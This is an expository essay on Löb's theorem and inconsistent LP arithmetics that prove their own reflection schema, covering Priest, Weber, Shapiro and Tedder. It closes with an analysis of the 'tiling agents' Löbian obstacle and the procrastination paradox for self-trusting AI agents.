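D2 and D3 are harder to prove. We cannot simply copy the proofs from Peano arithmetic, because they use material detachment freely and R# does not have that rule. R# also proves less than Peano arithmetic, even among negation-free theorems, as Friedman and Meyer (1992) showed in *Whither relevant arithmetic?*. D2 and D3 may still hold in R# and RM3#, but anyone who wants to apply Löb's theorem to these theories has to prove both conditions afresh.

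Meyer claims that his simple proof that 0 = 1 is not a theorem can itself be carried out within R#, and says that this "repeals" Gödel's second theorem. Is that compatible with Löb's theorem? It can be, if the statement he has in mind is not-Prov⟨0 = 1⟩. In R#, not-A is equivalent to A → 0 ≠ 0. So "0 = 1 is not provable" becomes

Prov⟨0 = 1⟩ → 0 ≠ 0.

This statement of consistency has 0 ≠ 0 on the right, whereas reflection for 0 = 1 has 0 = 1 there. Classically the difference does not matter, since 0 ≠ 0 implies every sentence, including 0 = 1. In R#, 0 ≠ 0 does not imply 0 = 1, because in the two-number arithmetic 0 ≠ 0 has the value b and 0 = 1 has the value f. Löb's theorem therefore does not yield a proof of 0 = 1 from this statement of consistency.

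The claim that 0 ≠ 0 is not provable, by contrast, becomes Prov⟨0 ≠ 0⟩ → 0 ≠ 0, which is an instance of reflection. If R# satisfied the three conditions and proved this claim, it would prove 0 ≠ 0 and contradict itself. This matches the limits Meyer reports, since his truth tables show that 0 = 1 is unprovable but cannot show the same for 0 ≠ 0. He has a good case that a relevant arithmetic can be shown by elementary means to avoid the worst outcome. But "repeals" seems too strong, because it remains as hard as before to prove that the arithmetic contains no contradictions.

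### Modus ponens or contraction?

Most logicians accept Löb's proof as a surprising theorem and blame Curry's paradox on the T-schema. Priest argues in his essay for Inference that this treats two very similar arguments too differently. People who restrict the T-schema hold that some of its instances are not true, but every instance of reflection for a sound arithmetic is true. To Priest, these instances seem true by the meaning of "prove", which is something like "establish", and he would expect an axiom system for arithmetic to be able to prove them. If it can do so without being trivial, Löb's proof must contain a mistake, presumably the same one as Curry's.

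That leaves contraction and modus ponens as candidates for rejection. Priest thinks giving up modus ponens is more promising, although contraction looks more doubtful at first, because some inconsistent arithmetics without modus ponens prove every truth about the natural numbers. Logicians have hardly studied arithmetic without contraction, and Priest suspects that many standard results about numbers would be lost.

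Beklemishev and Shamkanov give a further reason to doubt the other option. They construct a small modal system without contraction in which Gödel's second theorem fails. But they mention unpublished work by Shamkanov on a version of Peano arithmetic whose logic lacks contraction in general. In that theory, contraction still holds for sentences about provability, and Löb's proof requires it only for those sentences. So removing contraction from the logic may not block Löb's theorem once the arithmetic is added.

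Zach Weber, a philosopher at the University of Otago, replied in a letter to Inference. He agrees that both proofs should fail, and considers a classical way out, which is to distinguish two notions of provability. Then we only lose the ability to prove, in one sense, that everything provable in the other sense is true. Weber finds this less disturbing but thinks it leads to a regress and does not explain how Gödel's own argument, which relies on provable sentences being true, proves anything.

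Weber argues that if Priest gives up modus ponens, he can no longer rely on the proof of the collapsing lemma, which uses mathematical induction and then modus ponens. We know about the inconsistent arithmetics through this lemma. Priest could answer that he gives up modus ponens only as a rule that holds without exception. An LP reasoner may still use it by default where it expects no gluts, and one might not expect any in a proof about models. That seems a reasonable answer, but it makes the case for doing without modus ponens depend on reasoning that is not valid in LP.

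Weber also objects that "provable" changes its meaning in these theories. We can see from outside the theory that it contains all the truths of arithmetic, but we do not get them by the step-by-step derivations mathematicians use, because the theory lacks the rule that links the steps. This objection is the more serious one for a reasoner that has to find its own proofs, because a guarantee that the theory contains every arithmetical truth is of little use if the reasoner cannot derive the ones it needs.

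In a second letter to Inference (2022), the philosopher Jonas Becker Arenhart denies that either side has drawn the correct line between theorems and paradoxes. Classical logicians accept that some truths have no proof, while dialetheists accept that some falsehoods can be proved. Arenhart sees no neutral logic for deciding between them, and would judge each approach by its own standards and its usefulness for a given application. For a self-referential reasoner, the application is accepting A on learning that A is provable. LP lets the reasoner state the corresponding principle, Prov⟨A⟩ ⊃ A, without triviality. But from this principle and Prov⟨A⟩, the reasoner can infer only that either A holds or "A is provable" is a glut.

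## What does an arithmetic that proves its own soundness look like?

An arithmetic that proves Prov⟨A⟩ ⊃ A for every sentence A is inconsistent, even in LP, because Montague's argument about knowability does not need detachment. Let G be Gödel's sentence not-Prov⟨G⟩ ("this sentence is not provable"). Reflection for G, which is Prov⟨G⟩ ⊃ G, reduces to G, so the theory proves G. By D1 it also proves Prov⟨G⟩, which contradicts G.

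Priest argues in *In Contradiction* (2006) that ordinary mathematics is already in this position. He holds that whatever mathematicians prove is true because of what "prove" means, and that a proof of A also shows that A is provable. The argument about G then works for informal proof. Priest adds that people with finite brains learn to recognise proofs, so some axioms and rules must capture the standards of proof. "Provable" would then be definable in the language of arithmetic, and G would be a contradiction about numbers. This last step is doubtful, because to prove reflection for the defined predicate we would have to recognise those axioms as correct, and we may be unable to do so even if they describe our reasoning perfectly.

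Some arithmetics prove their own reflection schema, and we can work out the smallest ones by hand.

### Zero, one and many

Starting with the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can merge all those from 2 up into a single object called *many*. Addition and multiplication still make sense because the result never depends on which of the merged numbers we use. For example, 1 plus any number from 2 up is again a number from 2 up, so 1 + many = many. Merging only 0 and 2 would not work, because 0 + 1 and 2 + 1 would still be different numbers.

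The result is an LP model with three elements. An equation is true in this model if both sides stand for the same element. It is false if we can pick a number from the element on the left and a different number from the element on the right. Only *many* contains more than one number, so an equation is both true and false only when both sides stand for *many*.

| Equation | Value |
|---|---|
| 0 = 0 | t |
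| 1 = 1 | t |
| 0 = 1 | f |
| 1 = 2 | f |
| 2 = 2 | b |
| 2 = 3 | b |
| 1 + 1 = 2 | b |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | b |

LP's rules give the values of all other sentences. For example, "Every number differs from its successor" is b because it holds for 0 and 1, but *many* is its own successor and also differs from itself.

The three-number theory contains every sentence that is designated in this model. It is not trivial, since 0 = 1 has the value f. It includes the usual axioms of arithmetic, written with ⊃, but some of them have the value b. One example is the axiom that different numbers have different successors, (x + 1 = y + 1) ⊃ x = y. If x is 1 and y is 2, the left side is b and the right side is f, so the conditional is b. The theory therefore contains 1 + 1 = 2 + 1 and the axiom, but not 1 = 2.

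Mathematical induction also holds in every finite LP model, as Priest shows, no matter how we extend the language. Suppose that A(x) does not hold for every number, and take the first number for which it fails. If that number is 0, then not-A(0) holds. Otherwise A(x) holds for some number and fails for its successor, so the induction step is false. Either way, a premise of induction is false, so the material conditional holds.

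### The collapse lemma

The three-number theory contains every truth of ordinary arithmetic, including those that no classical axiom system can prove. This follows from the collapse lemma. J. Michael Dunn proved a form of it in 1979, and Priest gave the version for merged models in 1991:

In the merged model, every sentence keeps the truth value it has for the ordinary numbers, but it may also gain the other value.

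An ordinary truth therefore has the value t or b in the merged model, and an ordinary falsehood has f or b. The proof starts with equations. If an equation is true of the ordinary numbers, its two sides stand for the same number, and so for the same element of the merged model. If it is false, its two sides stand for different numbers, and picking those two numbers shows that it is false in the merged model.

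The connectives preserve this pattern because they are monotone and merging never removes a value from a part. Sentences of the form "every number is A" also preserve it, because every element of the merged model contains some ordinary number. If A is true of all the ordinary numbers, it is true of all the elements. If A is false of some number, it is false of the element containing that number.

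Weber objected that a proof like this one itself uses induction and modus ponens. In a footnote, Priest suggests collapsing a model of set theory as well. Every theorem of ordinary set theory, including the lemma, is then also a theorem of the collapsed theory. The lemma therefore belongs to a theory that dialetheists can accept, but they still need modus ponens to apply it.

The lemma holds for any merger that respects addition and multiplication. Tedder (2021), in *On Consistency and Decidability in Some Paraconsistent Arithmetics*, distinguishes two kinds of finite model. A heap model keeps some initial numbers separate and then cycles. The three-number model is a heap model whose cycle has one element. A cyclic model has no initial numbers outside the cycle, so counting eventually returns to 0.

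We can keep as many numbers distinct as we like, for instance all those below a trillion. Priest suggests that the inconsistent numbers might be larger than anything "humanly meaningful".

Paris and Sirokofskich (2008) fully classify the finite LP models of all the arithmetical truths in *On LP-Models of Arithmetic*. They report that every such model comes from merging the numbers of a classical model and then, in some cases, making further equations false as well as true. Their formula gives nine models with three elements. They also refute Priest's conjecture that the infinite models all arise in the same way.

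### How the theory proves reflection

We can calculate whether a sentence belongs to the three-number theory by looking up the values of its equations, applying the tables for the connectives, and checking "every" and "some" against the three elements. The theory is therefore *decidable*, which no consistent theory containing the usual axioms of arithmetic can be.

Arithmetic can define any decidable set of sentences, so there is a formula Prov(x) that is true of the code number of each sentence in the theory and false of every other number. We can fairly read Prov as "provable", because we could take every sentence that the decision procedure accepts as an axiom, and each would then have a one-line proof.

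The collapse lemma now gives two facts.

- If A is in the theory, then Prov⟨A⟩ is true of the ordinary numbers, so the theory contains Prov⟨A⟩.
- If A is not in the theory, then not-Prov⟨A⟩ is true of the ordinary numbers, so the theory contains not-Prov⟨A⟩.

A consistent classical theory cannot meet the condition on unprovable sentences, because it would then prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable, and so prove its own consistency. The three-number theory meets both conditions, and therefore proves reflection, Prov⟨A⟩ ⊃ A, for every A. This sentence is the disjunction "not-Prov⟨A⟩ or A". If A is in the theory, the disjunction follows from A. If A is not in the theory, then not-Prov⟨A⟩ is, and the disjunction follows from that.

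The theory also proves its own non-triviality. Since 0 = 1 is not in the theory, the theory contains not-Prov⟨0 = 1⟩. Priest gives this argument for every merged model whose theory has an axiom system, and concludes that in this sense Gödel's second theorem fails for inconsistent arithmetics.

The converse schema, A ⊃ Prov⟨A⟩, also holds. If A is in the theory, so is Prov⟨A⟩. If A is not in the theory, its negation is, because every sentence or its negation is designated. Prov therefore satisfies the material T-schema, although Prov⟨A⟩ and A need not have the same value.

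### In the three-number theory, every provability claim is a glut

Priest warns that a theory containing not-Prov⟨0 = 1⟩ might also contain Prov⟨0 = 1⟩. He does not work through the three-number case in his book, but the truth tables show that the theory in that case contains both.

Every sentence has a code number far above 1. In the coding by prime exponents, for example, the code of 0 = 0 is 90. In the merged model, ⟨A⟩ therefore stands for *many* for every sentence A. The claim that *many* is provable is at least true, because 0 = 0 is in the theory, and at least false, because 0 = 1 is not. So Prov⟨A⟩ always has the value b.

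This makes the proof of soundness much less impressive. Reflection holds for 0 = 1 only because a material conditional is always designated when its antecedent has the value b. For the same reason, the theory proves Prov⟨A⟩ ⊃ B for any A and B, including "if 0 = 0 is provable, then 0 = 1".

Keeping more numbers separate helps a little. If we write 1 as the successor of 0, and the successor symbol has the code 3, then 0 = 1 has the code number 90 × 7³, which is 30,870. Suppose we merge only the numbers above that and define a new predicate, "Prov(x) and x ≠ 30,870". It is true of the same ordinary numbers as Prov, since 0 = 1 is not in the theory. With this predicate, "0 = 1 is provable" has the value f, because 30,870 = 30,870 is true and not also false. The theory therefore proves that it is not trivial without also proving that it is.

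We achieved this only by writing the answer into the definition of "provable". We could do the same for other sentences with small codes, but infinitely many sentences still have codes among the merged numbers. If all those numbers form a single element, then for each of these sentences, the claim that it is provable is a glut.

### The sentences of Gödel and Henkin

Priest's argument that such theories contain both G and not-G uses the same two facts. If G is in the theory, so is Prov⟨G⟩, which is equivalent to not-G. If G is not in the theory, then not-G is, and so is not-Prov⟨G⟩. But not-Prov⟨G⟩ is equivalent to G, so G would be in the theory, which contradicts the assumption. The theory therefore contains G and, by the first case, not-G.

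Here G has to be the sentence not-Prov⟨G⟩ itself. If G were only materially equivalent to that sentence, G could be t while Prov⟨G⟩ was b, and the equivalence would still hold. This distinction makes no difference in the three-number theory, because even the usual Gödel sentence from the diagonal lemma has the value b.

Henkin's sentence H is equivalent to the statement that H is provable. Löb's theorem settles whether H is provable in classical arithmetic, but not in arithmetics based on LP. In his essay for Inference, Priest says that nobody knows whether H is provable in these inconsistent arithmetics, and credits Shapiro with raising the question.

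If H is the sentence Prov⟨H⟩, the truth tables for the three-number theory give it the value b, like every other claim about provability, so H and its negation are both theorems. This calculation does not extend to models in which the code of H stays separate. In such a model, the two facts about Prov are compatible with H being a theorem and Prov⟨H⟩ being at least true, or with H not being a theorem and Prov⟨H⟩ being only false.

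### What is the decision procedure worth?

Priest sees decidability as one of the attractions of inconsistent arithmetics. He writes that if one of these theories were the correct arithmetic, there would be an algorithm for solving any arithmetical problem. We can test this on Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

In the three-number model, the only element that could be an even number above 2 is *many*. It is both even and not even, since it contains 4 and 5, and both prime and not prime, since it contains 2 and 4. It is also the sum of *many* and *many*. Goldbach's conjecture therefore has the value b in the tables, and the theory proves both the conjecture and its negation. We learn nothing about even numbers from this result.

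Suppose we keep the numbers below n separate and merge the rest into one element. The conjecture then has the value f if some number below n is a counterexample, and b otherwise. So the theory always contains the negation of the conjecture, and contains the conjecture itself if and only if there is no counterexample below n. A mathematician could find that out by checking the numbers below n. The procedure decides whether any given sentence belongs to the theory, but for the sentences mathematicians care about, often both the sentence and its negation belong.

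### Shapiro's objection

In 2002 the philosopher Stewart Shapiro objected that the contradictions extend to claims a computer can check. Contradictions only about very large numbers might be tolerable. Priest sets out Shapiro's objection and answers it.

Let Proof(y, x) mean that y is the code of a proof of the sentence with code x, so that Prov(x) means "for some y, Proof(y, x)". The theory proves G, so some number g codes a proof of G. Proof(g, ⟨G⟩) is then true of the ordinary numbers, so the theory contains it by the collapse lemma. But G is the claim that no number codes a proof of G. Since the theory also contains G, it contains not-Proof(g, ⟨G⟩).

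We can check whether g codes a proof of G by decoding g and comparing each line with the axioms and rules. Shapiro accepts that this check can verify that g codes such a proof, but he asks how we could also verify that g doesn't, and what it would mean to say so.

Priest considers three replies. A dialetheist could reject the theory on the grounds that checkable relations are consistent, keep the theory but deny that its formula Proof describes actual proofs, or accept that something can be both provable and not provable. Priest chooses the third. In LP, he says, the truth and the falsity of an equation are separate questions, so checking that 37 = 37 is true does not settle whether it is also false. If g is 37, "g does not code a proof of G" is equivalent to 37 ≠ 37, which may hold in an inconsistent arithmetic. "G is not provable" then means that every number is distinct from the code of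 a proof of G, which does not rule out that such a proof exists.

According to Priest, this contradiction need not appear on paper. Proofs are abstract objects, like numbers, and the ink marks that represent them may behave consistently even if the proofs do not.

That account of what the contradiction means is coherent, but it greatly weakens the word "unprovable". Someone who runs a proof-checking program wants a rejected file not to be a proof, but on Priest's account, "this is not a proof" can be true of something that passes every line of the check. The theory's proof that 0 = 1 is unprovable therefore doesn't rule out a proof of 0 = 1.

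Shapiro also objected that Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent, since it can represent every relation of this checkable kind. Priest replies that the standard proof that it can do so fails if the numbers behave as the merged model describes. The proof assumes that a number has only one predecessor, but in one of his examples the numbers from 10 to 15 form a cycle, so 10 comes directly after both 9 and 15. Peano arithmetic would then be consistent but incomplete, because it would capture only some of the truths about these relations.

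Some classical models of arithmetic contain infinite numbers as well as the ordinary ones, and Priest describes what happens if we merge only the infinite ones. The contradictions are then confined to numbers that no computer ever reaches, so every equation between ordinary numbers keeps its classical value, as does every claim that a finite search can settle. But it follows from Shapiro's argument that the theory of this model has no axiom system. If it had one, "g codes a proof of G" would be a glut even though a finite search can settle it, which is impossible in this model. So a complete theory of this kind cannot have both a usable notion of proof and consistent facts about which numbers code proofs.

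Shapiro's *Inconsistency and Incompleteness, Revisited* (2019) corrects some errors in the original presentation and adds a version modelled on Curry's paradox. Shapiro tentatively concludes that even a dialetheist will find an interesting and complete arithmetic harder to obtain than it seems. He notes that the objection does not apply to Beall, who accepts true contradictions about truth but none in the language of arithmetic, where he reasons classically. Beall must therefore accept the limits that Gödel's theorems place on arithmetic, as classical logicians do.

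### Reflection with a conditional that detaches

The reflection schema of the three-number theory does not support modus ponens, because the theory contains Prov⟨0 = 1⟩ and Prov⟨0 = 1⟩ ⊃ 0 = 1, but not 0 = 1. We might instead try writing the schema with the RM3 conditional, →, or with ⇒, which has the value of its consequent whenever its antecedent is designated. The table shows the relevant combinations.

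| Prov⟨A⟩ | A | Prov⟨A⟩ ⊃ A | Prov⟨A⟩ ⇒ A | Prov⟨A⟩ → A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | b | b | b | f |
| b | b | b | b | b |
| b | f | b | f | f |
| f | f | t | t | t |

Tedder points out that the collapse lemma fails for sentences that contain a detachable conditional. But the enlarged theory is still decidable, and we can define its provability predicate without the new conditional. Prov⟨A⟩ therefore still has the value b for every A in the three-number model. So Prov⟨A⟩ → A holds if A is a theorem and has the value f if A is not, which is the same limit that Löb's theorem sets for a classical theory.

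In some other merged models, → does worse than that. If Prov⟨A⟩ is t and A is b, then A is a theorem, but Prov⟨A⟩ → A has the value f. For example, let A be "some number is its own successor", which is a glut in any heap model whose cycle has one element. If we keep the code of A separate from the merged numbers and add "or x = ⟨A⟩" to the definition of Prov, then Prov⟨A⟩ has the value t. The theory now proves both A and Prov⟨A⟩, but not Prov⟨A⟩ → A. The conditional ⇒ avoids this failure because Prov⟨A⟩ ⇒ A has the value b.

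Neither conditional can make every instance of the schema hold in a merged model where 0 = 1 has the value f. Let S be the sentence Prov⟨S⟩ → 0 = 1. If S were a theorem, Prov⟨S⟩ would be one too, and detachment would yield 0 = 1. So S has the value f. A conditional whose consequent is f can itself be f only if its antecedent is designated, so Prov⟨S⟩ is designated. Since S is f, Prov⟨S⟩ → S is also f. The same argument works for ⇒.

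This calculation relies on the fact that a single model gives every sentence a value, which a theory such as Meyer's R# does not do. It does not need the provability conditions D2 and D3, which nobody seems to have proved for relevant arithmetics.

### Relevant arithmetic and Tedder's axioms

The two-number arithmetic that Meyer used to prove R# non-trivial is a cyclic model. It is arithmetic modulo 2, which merges all the even numbers into 0 and all the odd numbers into 1. Each element contains many numbers, so even the equation 0 = 0 is a glut. Meyer and Chris Mortensen later extended the method to other finite sizes.

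The three-number model cannot replace arithmetic modulo 2 in Meyer's proof, because it violates the axiom about successors when that axiom is written with →. Both 1 and *many* have *many* as their successor, so "if 1 + 1 = 2 + 1 then 1 = 2" is b → f, which is f. In a cycle, such as arithmetic modulo 2, every number has exactly one predecessor, so the axiom holds.

| Sentence | Three-number model | Arithmetic modulo 2 |
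|---|---|---|
| 0 = 0 | t | b |
| 0 = 1 | f | f |
| 2 = 3 | b | f |
| 0 is not a successor | t | b |
| If 1 + 1 = 2 + 1 then 1 = 2 (with →) | f | t |

Tedder proves a general version of this contrast for Robinson's arithmetic, a weak theory with a few axioms about successor, addition and multiplication. Cyclic models satisfy the axioms written with ⇒ and a slightly weaker version written with →. Finite heap models satisfy neither version. So with a detachable conditional, a finite model can satisfy these axioms or make 0 = 0 true without also making it false, but it can't do both.

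Cyclic models also violate some simple principles about order. In arithmetic modulo 3, for example, 2 + 2 = 1, so 2 ≤ 1 holds. The principle "if x ≤ 1, then x = 0 or x = 1", written with → or ⇒, therefore fails for x = 2.

Arithmetic modulo 2 gives the same result about reflection as the three-number model. Coding by prime exponents gives every sentence an even code, so ⟨A⟩ always stands for 0, and Prov⟨A⟩ again has the value b for every A. The theory of this model therefore proves the reflection principle Prov⟨A⟩ → A exactly when A is one of its theorems.

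R# is much weaker than the theory of this model. It misses some theorems of Peano arithmetic, and according to Priest it is consistent. The theories of merged models contain every arithmetical truth but also many falsehoods. None of these theories proves all and only the truths of arithmetic, and by Gödel's theorem no axiomatizable theory could.

So far, the only axiom system for a merged model has been the list of all sentences that pass the calculation. Tedder (2014), in *Axioms for Finite Collapse Models of Arithmetic*, gives a better one, using the logic with ⇒ so that modus ponens is valid. The system for the cyclic models consists of some standard arithmetical axioms and one axiom about the cycle. It proves exactly the sentences that hold in these models, and Tedder reports a similar result for the heap models.

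These axioms partly answer Weber's objection that inconsistent arithmetics contain the arithmetical truths but don't provide step-by-step derivations of them. A reasoner can now derive theorems by modus ponens. But each derivation shows only that a sentence holds in a particular finite model, which the reasoner could also have found out by calculating the sentence's value in that model.

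## Could an agent use such a logic to trust itself and its successors?

An agent that acts on its proofs has a practical use for the reflection schema. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) describes such an agent, which takes an action only after proving that the action achieves its goal. One possible action is to build another agent, perhaps a more capable one, that follows the same rule. A design "tiles" if an agent of that design can approve a successor of the same design, which can approve another in turn.

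### From "my successor proved it" to "it is so"

From here on, let G be the sentence "the goal comes about" instead of Gödel's sentence, and let a be "the successor takes this action". Before building the successor, the parent has to prove that whatever the successor does will make G true. The parent can read the successor's program, so it knows that the successor acts only when it has a proof. For any action, the parent can then try to argue as follows.

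1. a → Prov⟨a → G⟩. (the successor's design)
2. Prov⟨a → G⟩ → (a → G). (reflection)
3. a → (a → G). (from lines 1 and 2, by transitivity)
4. a → G. (from line 3, by contraction)

The parent uses line 2 to get from what the successor has proved (line 1) to what will happen (line 4). If the successor reasons in the same classical theory as the parent, Löb's theorem applies, and the parent can prove line 2 only if it can already prove a → G. So it would have to prove separately, for each action the successor might take, that the action works.

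Requiring an agent to predict its successor's actions defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) restates Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle, which requires a theory of trust to allow for a parent that cannot predict what its successor will do. The parent should instead rely on general facts about how the successor decides.

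The parent cannot exclude harmful actions from the design alone either. To show the successor will not take a harmful action, the parent would have to prove not-Prov⟨a → G⟩. That claim implies the theory is consistent, which, by Gödel's second theorem, the parent cannot prove.

A theory can prove reflection for some weaker theories, so the parent could build a successor that reasons in one of those. That successor would then need a still weaker theory for its own successor. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains that the agents' mathematical strength would tend to decrease with each generation. Starting with a very strong theory only delays the problem, because even if we measure strength by transfinite ordinals, every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

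### The proposal to use LP

*Paraconsistent Tiling Agents*, a draft shared on an online research forum in 2015, proposed a way around the obstacle. The draft was a file linked from a forum post, *Tiling Agents*, and this account relies on the discussion under that post. The proposed agents reason in PA⋆, a version of Peano arithmetic based on LP. The draft claimed that PA⋆ proves its own reflection schema, and that the trust a parent agent needs in its successors then follows "trivially".

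One commenter pointed out that this requires a version of reflection with a variable, because the parent has to make a claim about all actions at once, of the form "for every x, if my successor proves that action x works, then action x works". Reflection for each sentence separately does not imply this claim.

The claim about reflection is credible if PA⋆ contains more than Peano's axioms and LP's rules. An arithmetic that proves reflection for every sentence proves both Gödel's sentence and its negation, but Peano's axioms with LP's rules alone yield only theorems of classical Peano arithmetic, which is presumably consistent. The addition may be the "internally provable T-schema" mentioned in the draft. The theories of merged numbers show that an arithmetic in LP can prove reflection without being trivial.

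The choice of conditional in the schema matters. If PA⋆ proved reflection for every sentence with → or ⇒, and also met the three derivability conditions, it would be trivial by Löb's argument. The author also believed, wrongly, that RM3 can have the full T-schema. The natural reading is therefore Prov⟨A⟩ ⊃ A, and with ⊃ the parent's argument is invalid. For a counterexample, let P be Prov⟨a ⊃ G⟩, and suppose that a is t, P is b and G is f.

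| Line | Value |
|---|---|
| 1. a ⊃ P | b |
| 2. P ⊃ (a ⊃ G) | b |
| 3. a ⊃ (a ⊃ G) | f |
| 4. a ⊃ G | f |

In this case the successor acts and fails, and "the successor's theory proves that the action works" is a glut. The parent accepts lines 1 and 2 but may not infer line 3, because ⊃ is not transitive in LP. It may infer only

(a ⊃ G) or (P and not-P).

In the three-number theory every claim about provability is a glut, so the second half always holds and the parent learns nothing.

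Beall would presumably advise the parent to reject "P and not-P" and so accept a ⊃ G. The parent may be right to do this in most cases, but its trust in its successor would then rest on a judgement it has not proved. A classical parent could make the same kind of judgement without changing its logic, by assuming that its successor's theory is sound.

### An agent that approves every action

The commenter also asked whether an agent using PA⋆ would do better than one using BAD, a theory consisting of Peano arithmetic plus an axiom stating that BAD itself is consistent. BAD is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem, and because its logic is classical, it proves that every action achieves every goal.

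The three-number theory proves that every action achieves every goal, just as BAD does, even though it does not prove 0 = 1. In arithmetic, an agent describes its own action with a sentence a such as "program p outputs 1", where p is the code number of its program. That number is among the merged ones, and some programs with merged code numbers output 1 while others do not, so a has the value b. This makes a ⊃ G designated for every goal G.

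We can avoid this by keeping the agent's own code number separate from the merged ones. But only finitely many numbers can be kept separate in a finite model, so in an endless series of successors with different programs, all but finitely many would have merged code numbers.

### A stricter test for actions

The draft recognised that an agent might prove both that an action achieves G and that it does not, and suggested that the agent could do something else "upon realizing the contradiction". A second commenter objected that the formalism contains no such reasoner. The agent only searches for a proof and acts when it finds one. The commenter suggested building the caution into the sentence that the agent has to prove:

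(a implies G) and not (a implies not-G).

The commenter expected trouble with this test too, because it amounts to saying that the action *consistently* achieves G, and consistency seemed hard to express in a paraconsistent logic. The draft's author was more hopeful, replying that the test merely requires a to imply that G is only true. The author thought paraconsistent agents ought to use the test, since otherwise they would take actions they can prove will not achieve the goal.

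The truth tables support the commenter.

| a | G | Test with ⊃ | Test with → |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | t | t |
| t | b | b | f |
| t | f | f | f |
| b | t | b | t |
| b | b | b | b |
| b | f | f | f |
| f | any value | f | f |

With either ⊃ or ⇒, the test passes the same cases, including the one where a is t and G is b, so passing does not show that G is just true. The RM3 conditional → blocks this case because t → b is f. But the test with → still passes when a and G are both b. No formula built from →, "not", "and" and "or" could prevent that, because such formulas are always b when all their atoms are b.

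Suppose an agent with the three-number theory has a tank containing two litres of water, wants it to contain five, and considers pouring in another two. In that theory, 2 + 2 = 5 has the value b, and so does the sentence saying that the agent pours. The plan passes both versions of the test, but when the agent pours in the water, the tank contains only four litres.

In the version with ⊃, the second half of the test, not-(a ⊃ not-G), is equivalent to "a and G", and the whole test always has the same value as "a and G". So, oddly, the agent may act only once it has proved that it will act. This can work in classical logic. Suppose the agent takes the action exactly when it proves "a and G", and can prove both this fact about itself and a → G. Then it can prove that if "a and G" is provable, "a and G" holds. By Löb's theorem it proves "a and G", and acts. An LP agent cannot rely on this argument,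 because its sentence "a and G" resembles Henkin's sentence, which LP arithmetics need not settle in the way classical arithmetic does.

A test on the theory would do better than a test on one sentence. The agent could act if its theory proves a ⊃ G and fails to prove a ⊃ not-G. If the theory is that of a single model, it lacks a ⊃ not-G only when that sentence has the value f, which requires both a and G to be t. The agent then knows that G is true and not also false. But when the parent reasons about a successor that uses this test, it has to write "fails to prove" as not-Prov⟨a ⊃ not-G⟩, and in LP that sentence does not exclude Prov⟨a ⊃ not-G⟩. In the three-number theory, for every action, the parent can prove that the action passes the test.

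### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried to solve the problem in classical logic by giving each agent its own theory from a sequence T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Each theory proves reflection for the next one but not for itself. All of them are at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, so the agents never lose all ability to trust their successors.

The simplest theories of this kind are inconsistent. T₀ can prove that any of its own proofs becomes a proof in T₁ if we raise every index by one. Since T₀ proves T₁ sound, it then proves itself sound, and by Löb's theorem it proves everything. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff added a condition to the axioms that blocks this argument and keeps the theories consistent, but the theories still prove falsehoods. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that makes this unavoidable.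 If every theory in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, the theories have only nonstandard models, which contain infinite "numbers" besides the ordinary ones.

In the paradox, each agent in an endless series wants someone to press a button at some time, no matter when. Each knows that the next agent will act only on a proof that someone presses the button, and it trusts such proofs. It concludes that someone will press the button even if it does nothing now, so it does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody presses the button. The agents' theories still prove "someone presses the button at some time", which can be true in a nonstandard model because the time may be an infinite number.

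The flaw does not depend on formal proof. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reproduces it with agents that consult an oracle about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Each agent needs to press the button only if it is not certain that a later agent will. In the only consistent assignment, every agent is certain that someone will press it from that point on, even if nobody ever does.

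Some participants in that discussion found it hard to take the paradox seriously. It requires an endless chain of agents passing the task along, and in a finite universe the last agent would have to press the button. Discounting would probably help too, because a late press would be worth less than an early one. The reply was that anyone can see that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a theory of good reasoning ought to capture that. This is fair, but it makes the paradox more a test of our understanding than a forecast of what a real machine would do.

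An agent that reasons strictly in LP escapes the paradox. Let B be "someone presses the button later". The agent accepts Prov⟨B⟩ ⊃ B, and it knows Prov⟨B⟩ from its successor's design, but it cannot detach B. It therefore has no proof that it may leave the task to its successor, but it also cannot trust its successor with any other task. If it used modus ponens by default, as in minimally inconsistent LP, it would presumably infer B and put off pressing the button. *A simple model of the Loebstacle* describes a similar trade-off in general terms, in which the strongest remedies lead to inconsistency and weaker ones can lead to indefinite procrastination.

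### Does a proof of success guarantee success?

The paradox led the first commenter to ask when an agent's proof that an action achieves G implies that it really does. The commenter wondered whether there is a class of sentences such that every theorem of PA⋆ in the class is true of the ordinary numbers. One candidate was the class of Π₁ sentences, though the commenter did not expect this to work. A Π₁ sentence says that every number passes some test that a finite calculation can decide. Goldbach's conjecture has this form, and so do some safety goals, such as "at no time does the agent destroy the world", if we can calculate what happens up to any given time.

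The commenter's doubt was justified. If PA⋆ proves reflection for every sentence, it proves its Gödel sentence, a Π₁ sentence that is true exactly when no number codes a proof of it in PA⋆. The sentence is false because PA⋆ proves it. So a proof in PA⋆ does not guarantee truth, even for a Π₁ sentence.

In the draft's defense, one could reply that the false theorem is about proofs and, in LP, need not affect claims about buttons or tanks. According to the draft, almost everything of interest in PA⋆ is consistent. That may be so, but the theory's theorems don't show which sentences are safe. For a theory of merged numbers, the collapse lemma does provide a criterion. If A is a theorem and not-A is not, then A has the value t and is true of the ordinary numbers.

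A classical construction does guarantee Π₁ theorems. In Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, the theory Tₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and one further axiom:

If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

If ZFC, the standard set theory, is consistent, Tₙ can check by calculation that the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, and so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But Tₙ cannot prove that no number codes such a proof, which prevents T₀ from concluding that it is consistent.

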